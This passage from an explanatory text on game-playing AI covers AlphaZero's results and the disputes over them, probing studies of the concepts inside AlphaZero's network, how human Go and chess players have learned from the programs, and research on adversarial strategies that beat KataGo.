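| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
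| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The 89-point gap in the bottom row means that AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead, should score about 37% against the complete program that beat the European champion 5–0. Most of the evidence for these ratings comes from games between programs, so they are an uncertain guide to results against people. Even so, very few Go players could expect to do as well, however long they thought.

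The network's design also contributed to the improvement. Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games and found that a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. To compare self-play with learning from human games, they trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

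### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero used the same loop without the Go-specific parts. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training positions out of each one. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero dropped it for all three games. AlphaZero also always used the latest weights, whereas AlphaGo Zero had tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of their games, much as Samuel's Beta took over Alpha's formula.

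Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in December 2018, in a paper titled *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero's shogi opponent, Elmo, was the 2017 computer champion.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Program overtaken during training | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | AlphaGo (Lee Sedol version), after 30 hours |
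| Final opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result for AlphaZero | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

Training times were short because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's chips. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which would have taken more than two years on one chip. In the 2017 experiments, it trained on 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi.

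During the matches, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish and 25 million for Elmo. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth. To get these results from far fewer positions, AlphaZero must have evaluated positions better, chosen better ones to examine, or both.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played chess could not play Go.

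### The dispute over the first Stockfish match

In the first match, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Chess players were amazed, but some objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*.

Romstad objected to the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, although Stockfish's programmers had worked hard on when it should spend more time on a move. The match used a year-old version of Stockfish running 64 parallel searches, far more than anyone had properly tested. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions already examined, which Romstad considered much too little for so many searches. He expected far more draws under normal conditions.

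The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer, while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop. AlphaZero did train on hardware of that scale, but it played the match on one machine with four specialized chips. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) later compared the speed of each chip to that of a commercially available graphics card. Stockfish ran 64 searches in parallel, which was well beyond an ordinary laptop of the time.

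The match in the *Science* paper addressed most of the complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide the time as it liked. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer championship. DeepMind also played AlphaZero against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won all the matches by a large margin.

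Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero also lost six games, after losing none in the first match. Its score fell from 64% to 57.5%, cutting its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 52, though longer thinking times may simply produce more draws. According to chess24, a chess news site, the critics had implied that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions. The second match makes that very unlikely.

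Romstad called the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish a comparison of "apples to orangutans", an objection that can't be fully answered. Stockfish can't use chips designed for neural networks, and AlphaZero is slow without them, so no match on identical hardware would be fair to both.

### The strongest engines in 2026

Stockfish is again the strongest chess program in 2026, though it is very different from the version AlphaZero beat. It won the latest season of the Top Chess Engine Championship in April, beating a newcomer, Reckless, 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row.

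The public program most similar to AlphaZero is Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built from DeepMind's published description. It lost 11 championship finals to Stockfish between 2019 and 2025. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reported that Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 in the last of these finals.

Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. But it now scores positions with a small, fast neural network instead of a hand-written formula. The developers trained the network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. In their notes on Stockfish 17, they had already called Leela's data essential to their training.

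Much of Stockfish's evaluation of positions therefore comes indirectly from the kind of self-play that AlphaZero introduced to top-level chess. Stockfish still uses the older alpha-beta search, and people still choose some of its network's inputs, including a new set that describes pairs of pawns. The 2018 results led Silver and colleagues to question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in chess. Alpha-beta search has done very well since then, with the help of a learned evaluation function.

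Go has no championship that shows as clearly which program is strongest. KataGo is probably the strongest that anyone can download. It uses AlphaZero's loop and Monte Carlo tree search, but David Wu, who created KataGo, put some Go knowledge back in, such as information about ladders. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point of the board, so it learns more from each game than it would from the winner alone.

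### "Without human knowledge"

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero has "without Human Knowledge" in its title and describes the program as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, no piece values, no opening book and no endgame tables. Its designers did supply the following:

- **Rules:** The program knew every legal move, the position it led to and the result of any finished game. It used this knowledge throughout its search as well as on the real board.
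- **Board encoding:** In chess the network received 119 grids. They showed where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions and tracked such things as castling rights and repetitions. Another 73 grids represented the possible moves.
- **Search method:** DeepMind's programmers wrote the Monte Carlo tree search, and training did not change how it worked.
- **Network design:** The network's layers looked for the same local patterns all over the board, an arrangement that suits Go particularly well.
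- **Settings:** People chose the number of simulations, the size of the weight adjustments and the maximum length of a game. They also scaled the random noise to the usual number of legal moves.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought the blank-slate claim was overstated. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treated AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together and argued that their success showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". His main example was the tree search, but he also cited the network design, AlphaGo Zero's use of rotations and reflections, and the designers' knowledge of Go. Fan Hui, the former European champion, co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

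Marcus compared these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. That system was closer to a blank slate, because it received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the joystick moves, and it used no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed and not reported the result. He had no evidence of that, but his argument depends only on the Atari system being worse at Go, which is very likely.

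DeepMind's own measurements support Marcus's view that what people built into the programs was important. Removing the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points, and the improvements to the network raised it by about 1,200. DeepMind openly listed the game knowledge its programs used in both the AlphaGo Zero paper and the first AlphaZero paper, though the papers' titles and summaries make a broader claim.

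The *Science* paper does not mention Marcus, but it defines "tabula rasa" more narrowly, as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". Its evidence is that the same method worked in three games, which is a good answer to the charge that DeepMind had built in knowledge of Go. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board, but it still beat AlphaGo Zero. The network design suits chess much less well than Go, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move, but it worked there too. The detailed encoding of moves was also unnecessary. With a plain list of moves instead, training in chess and shogi was slightly slower, but the final result was almost the same.

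The narrower definition doesn't address Marcus's point about tree search, because a search method for board games in general isn't specific to any one game. He and DeepMind were partly arguing about different things. Marcus wanted to know how much an intelligent system needs to have built in, a question he had debated with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in October 2017. By Marcus's account, LeCun denied that an AI system needed any of the ten items on Marcus's list to be innate, including representations of objects and of cause and effect. AlphaZero doesn't settle that debate, since its designers built in a good deal but almost none of those items.

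Where AlphaZero's skill at chess came from depends more on the kind of knowledge its designers gave it than on the amount. Samuel chose the features his program used to judge a position, and the Deep Blue team chose both the features and nearly all the weights. AlphaZero's designers told it how the pieces move and what counts as a win, but not whether a queen is worth more than a pawn or whether a king is safer in the corner, so it had to learn this from games against itself.

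Marcus also objected that people can learn the rules of a new game, while these programs needed programmers to supply them. That was true of AlphaZero, though DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to plan its moves without using built-in rules in its search.

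## What human players have learned from the programs

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could have learned chess without any of the ideas that people use to describe it. It could also have learned ideas that nobody knew. Researchers have looked for both kinds of ideas inside its network, and others have checked whether professionals play better now that they can study with such programs.

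### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used a method called probing to search AlphaZero's neural network for concepts such as "king safety", which are not labelled in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was one of the researchers.

Each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network turns the output of the layer before it into a new list of 16,384 numbers, called activations. For probing, a concept is any formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues took many concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept and each layer, they looked for weights w and a constant b that would bring

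w · z + b

as close as possible to the concept's value. Here z is the list of activations, and w · z is their weighted sum. This formula is the probe. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns its output into a probability. The researchers fitted the probes to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others, without changing AlphaZero's own weights. They scored most probes by

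r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the concept's average).

A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The researchers deliberately kept the probe simple, because a more powerful one might compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero. For comparison, they also ran probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network, where many of the concepts scored low.

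According to the paper's 2021 version, probes of the trained network predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. They could also detect whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate in one. Some concepts scored low in every layer, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns.

A high score means the activations contain information about a concept. But the network may not use that information to choose moves, or it may have learned a different quantity that usually rises and falls with the concept. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) instead measures how the moves favoured at each layer of a chess network would change quantities such as Stockfish's score for threats.

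### The order in which AlphaZero learned

McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on copies of the network saved over a million training steps, each an adjustment of the weights. Many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 steps, then became much easier. Material was the first major influence on AlphaZero's evaluation of positions, and king safety and mobility became important later. By about 128,000 steps, its piece values were close to the ones chess players use.

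Kramnik studied games between successive versions before he saw these results, and described much the same order. The version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated exchanges and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. The next version, at 64,000, improved mainly at judging attacks on the king.

The variety of AlphaZero's opening moves changed in the opposite direction from that of human players. The researchers measured variety as entropy, which is shown in the table as the number of equally popular first moves that would have the same entropy.

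| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, during training | 20 | about 7 |
| Recorded human games, from 1400–1800 to the late 20th century | about 1.3 | about 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves in chess equally likely and gradually dropped the bad ones. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and they took centuries to adopt alternatives. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the two histories differ. The human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its beginner games.

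AlphaZero did not always settle on the same openings in different training runs. Many experts now consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, equally good. Two runs gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin defence, while two others strongly favoured the alternative. People had long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

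Probing can only find concepts that somebody has already written down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find the others. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

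v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t.

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations t steps into the chosen line and a rejected one. The weights therefore identify a feature that is more present throughout the chosen line, whether or not people have a name for it. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

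Many of the results were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in grandmasters' games and, separately, from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

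The novelty test doesn't rule out that a grandmaster knew the idea. It also relies on AlphaZero's activations, which may represent AlphaZero's games in more detail than human games simply because the network trained on its own games. A better test is whether the best human players can find the moves.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

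| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead, where Black could drive it back to e3 by pushing a pawn to h6. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's shelter. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn still on h7. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but not in this combination. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

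With so few puzzles, luck could explain much of the improvement. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, 8 or more rises among 10 changes would happen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula applied to their counts gives at least 0.3. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

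It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them only to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help settle the question, but the study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, had none.

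Even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for the bishop concept had in common. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain chess programs' moves and scored the explanations by how well their ideas applied to new positions. The models did poorly, often describing superficial features of the board. Their average score nearly tripled with a method that looks for properties present in one line of play but absent from another. The method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

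The concepts may also be narrower than they seem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It examines a different network, which is rated 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

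Go offers much more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. A move's quality was

100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human's move),

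with both chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game.

The quality of human play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs, the first move that departed from known sequences was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because these novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60.

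These small gains add up over a game. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so gaining 0.6 percentage points on each would add about 18 percentage points to the chance of beating an opponent who had not improved. However, this is based on KataGo's estimates, which assume far more accurate play in the rest of the game than people manage. A competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the data suggest the programs have had a minimal effect on human performance.

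The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes better evidence from an earlier study by Shin and others. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

### Memorising or understanding

Shin and colleagues found evidence that professionals had done more than memorise the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest showed a similar improvement. Move quality also improved for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also got better at replying to moves that KataGo would not have chosen, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

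Memorising whole openings therefore can't explain all of the improvement, but players can also memorise parts of openings. Go has many standard sequences for a single corner, and a player can use one even when the whole-board position is new. A memorised sequence may also be good without being KataGo's first choice. Shin and colleagues' tests don't rule out this kind of memorisation.

Other evidence also suggests that players copy the programs. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, when the public gained access to such a program. Ryu Dong-wan, who trains young players in Seoul, told Kyunghyang Shinmun in 2026 that students who rely on the programs too much may stop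 thinking for themselves. He wants them to understand why a program chooses a move.

### How much human play has changed

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new families of openings appeared, and players in the early 20th century had changed the game far more. This history of openings suggests that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, exaggerated when he said, after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

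Beheim concludes that people and programs converged on similar openings. The evidence is indirect because the sample excludes the programs' own games, but professionals who study with the programs would probably have abandoned the old families of openings if the programs had refuted them. Much has changed within those families, however. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in March 2026 that professionals had largely dropped the old standard sequences.

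Neural-network programs have had less effect on chess. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish to assess 11.6 million moves from games involving leading players between 1985 and 2021. The best players improved over the period as chess programs grew stronger, but made no measurable gain after neural-network programs arrived. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had changed his style, yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than at his peak in the early 2010s. The study left out the first ten moves of each game, so it would have missed any improvement in those moves.

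Chess players probably had less left to learn than Go professionals, who had no program at their own level until AlphaGo. Chess players had been training with programs stronger than any human since the mid-2000s.

In both games, people have learned from the programs, but slowly and only in part. According to Segye Ilbo, professionals still can't explain many of the programs' moves, and often abandon a recommended line because they can no longer follow it. In July 2026 the same newspaper reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had beaten KataGo by 4½ points in the second game of a match, after starting with a two-stone advantage.

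## How superhuman Go programs can still be beaten

AlphaGo led Lee Sedol 3–0 and had already won the match before their fourth game in Seoul on 13 March 2016. Many observers doubted that Lee could win a single game.

### Lee Sedol's Move 78

Lee played White. He took secure territory along the edges and in the corners, and let AlphaGo build influence at the top and in the centre. He then invaded that area, which made the game depend on one large fight. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* suggests that he wanted to avoid a contest of many small gains, at which the program excelled. By move 76, commentators had begun to think the game was lost for him. On move 78, he wedged a stone into AlphaGo's position in the centre. Gu Li, a top Chinese professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it.

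AlphaGo replied badly on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate did not collapse until move 87. Hassabis tweeted during the game that the program had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87", according to techyes' *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016). AlphaGo then played very bad moves until move 101, and resigned after move 180, when its estimate had fallen below 20%.

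Part of the explanation is the low prior AlphaGo gave Lee's move. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had put the probability of the wedge below 1 in 10,000. With a prior that low, the search would hardly have examined the move. The Go writer David Ormerod similarly suggested that the search had dropped a line that looked irrelevant but mattered.

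The low prior explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the wedge, but not why it replied badly. When AlphaGo chose move 79, the wedge was already on the board and the search started from that position, so the search must also have overlooked or misevaluated what could follow.

DeepMind's public account after the game was more general. The Korean news site beSUCCESS quoted David Silver as saying that because AlphaGo teaches itself, nobody can easily predict where it will have "holes in its knowledge", and that internal tests alone rarely reveal them.

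AlphaGo also fell behind in game five, after playing poorly between moves 48 and 58, but it recovered and won. Michael Redmond suspected that it had missed a technique called the tombstone squeeze. People learn this as a pattern, but a program that hasn't learned it has to calculate a long sequence of moves.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Lee had found one weakness, under pressure, in a program that nobody outside DeepMind could study. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, which anyone can download. They trained a second program, the attacker, with a version of AlphaZero's training loop in which the opponent was always a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak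 versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It took one corner and scattered stones through the territory that KataGo had surrounded elsewhere. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules in use, they stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the area around them. When KataGo played without search, it passed too early, the attacker passed in turn, and the game ended. The network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning had been above 99.5%. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but it could not beat KataGo when it ran even 32 simulations per move.

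Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

### The encircled group

A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go players call these points its liberties. The new attacker usually won as follows:

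1. It placed a small group of stones that looked dead.
2. KataGo surrounded this group, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounded the ring from outside.
4. It filled the ring's last liberties and captured the whole ring, which decided the game.

KataGo could usually have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker began its encirclement on move 74, and KataGo could have escaped at any time until move 189. They thought someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

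The attacker, using 600 simulations per move, won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat professionals.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans when it ran 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

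The attacker was nevertheless bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. An amateur can therefore beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats the amateur. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because a score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it and far above every human player.

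People can use the same trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two extra stones when he beat KataGo in 2026.

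Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another open Go program, when it was running 100,000 simulations per move, and other people beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker did worse against programs it had not practised on, but it still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat.

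### What deeper search can and cannot fix

More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

After training against deeper searches, the attacker partly made up for them by setting traps that took longer to close. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games against a shallower search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, and let it run a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

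The search depends on the network, so if the network rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, moves that would save it appear unnecessary and get few visits. Lines that end before the capture also get good scores. The search can correct the error only by reaching positions that the network evaluates as lost, and those may be many moves ahead.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began adding hand-picked positions with rings of stones to its training in December 2022. Only about 0.08% of its self-play games started from them, but by May 2023 the original attacker no longer won against versions that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version running 4,096 simulations per move.

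Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that the reliance on local patterns caused KataGo's weakness.

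| Program under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | not given | 78% |

All these attackers used some form of the ring. Training each attacker in the first three rows took between 9 and 26% as much computation as training the program it beat. The transformer was a weaker player than KataGo and had far less training, so its result is weaker evidence of how a stronger transformer would do. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never practised against it.

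The arms race also weakened the program, which won only about a third of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from. Deep search did protect it against some attackers. One newly trained attacker won 81% of its games when the program used 512 simulations, but only 4% when the program used 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. It then needs to recapture a stone, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations. Deeper search defended against it better than against the rings.

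Pelrine could still beat the December 2023 version of KataGo by hand when it played without search. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, his method requires more precision when the program searches more deeply, and it is hard for people to learn. The repairs have therefore probably made KataGo harder for people to beat.

Later work has not shown that the problem is solved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence of flaws in programs trained this way, though it does not repeat the attacks. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

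In 2026 KataGo released its own transformer network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement, *Transformers are here*, but reports no test against rings. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that changing the design won't be enough by itself to remove the weakness. But the new network is much stronger, and only a newly trained attacker could show whether it has the same weakness.

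### Why self-play leaves gaps

KataGo learns which groups are safe mainly from the results of its own games, and large rings rarely appear in those games. When one does, both sides are using the same network, so if that network wrongly rates the ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it and the error rarely leads to a loss. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining cause, because changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. Tesauro worried in 1995 that a chess or Go program might similarly settle on a strategy that works only against itself.

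In theory, an idealised form of self-play eventually reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops long before that and visits only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, mostly those that good play tends to produce. The attacker's opening moves were so poor that a program training against itself would have been unlikely to explore the positions that followed.

Wu has suggested that the network may misjudge a ring of stones because it counts the same liberties repeatedly. To judge a group, the network passes information from stone to stone and adds up the liberties, and in a ring that information can travel all the way round. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Changing a single stone to break a ring could dramatically alter KataGo's evaluation, even when the change had almost no effect on the state of the game.

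Gaps in self-play can explain how the error survived for years, but not why KataGo's network failed to learn a general rule even after seeing many examples. In the arms race, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an attacker, and it learned to beat each attacker. The next one then won with a ring of a different size, in a different place or with different stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to handle.

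Programmers have fixed some other gaps by hand. ELF OpenGo often misjudged the capturing sequences called ladders, but KataGo avoids this because Wu built in information about them. He also supplied many variations of an opening sequence that is too complicated for the program to learn reliably by itself. But programmers can only fix weaknesses they know about, and people had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues discovered that anyone could exploit the rings.

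### Whether the programs understand Go

Some people have concluded that the programs were never as good as they seemed. Tseng and colleagues cite a LessWrong forum discussion titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". A stronger version of this view is that the programs never understood Go.

The failures concern one of the first things a beginner learns, which is to check whether a group can escape capture. Wang and colleagues also built a position in which Black is sure to win by following a simple rule, which is to connect two of Black's groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games.

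Professional games constantly depend on whether groups are safe, so a program with no ability to judge this could not beat professionals. KataGo has evidently learned a way of judging safety that works for nearly every group that arises in ordinary play but fails for some unusual ones. Researchers who probe AlphaZero's network for human concepts have to allow for the possibility that what they find also matches the human concept only in ordinary positions.

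On average, KataGo is far stronger than people, but it plays some positions very badly. Tseng and colleagues proposed a test for such weaknesses. A program is "human-robust" if its games contain no point where a reasonably skilled person could take over a few decisions and consistently get a much better result. None of the programs they defended against attack passed. Nobody knows how many weaknesses remain, but researchers have found three quite different kinds by training adversarial programs: the early pass, the ring and the gift.

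The unpatched version of KataGo could beat any professional who did not know about rings, but it would have lost a match to a well-prepared expert. Hsu had made the same point about Deep Thought's weakness in matches.

Human experts have blind spots too. Gu Li did not foresee Move 78, and for 30 years nearly all leading backgammon players chose an opening move that they later abandoned because of TD-Gammon. These mistakes usually did much less damage than losing a whole ring of stones. People also correct their mistakes more easily. A novice who hears about the ring once can defend against most versions of it, while KataGo remained vulnerable even after months of extra training.

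However, the comparison is not entirely fair to the programs. Wang and colleagues could practise for as long as they liked against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. Nobody can practise that way against Lee Sedol, so it is unknown what a similar attacker would find in the play of the best humans.

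## Beating the programmer and beating the best humans

A program can play better than the person who wrote it and still play far worse than the best humans. The gap between these two standards depends on how well the programmer plays.

### How well the designers played

Samuel and the programmers of Deep Blue, Chinook and AlphaGo were all well below world championship standard. Samuel called himself "not a very good checker player". The title of Hsu's talk on Deep Blue's chips included "While Knowing Nothing About Chess", and he admitted in a note that he had known "close to nothing".

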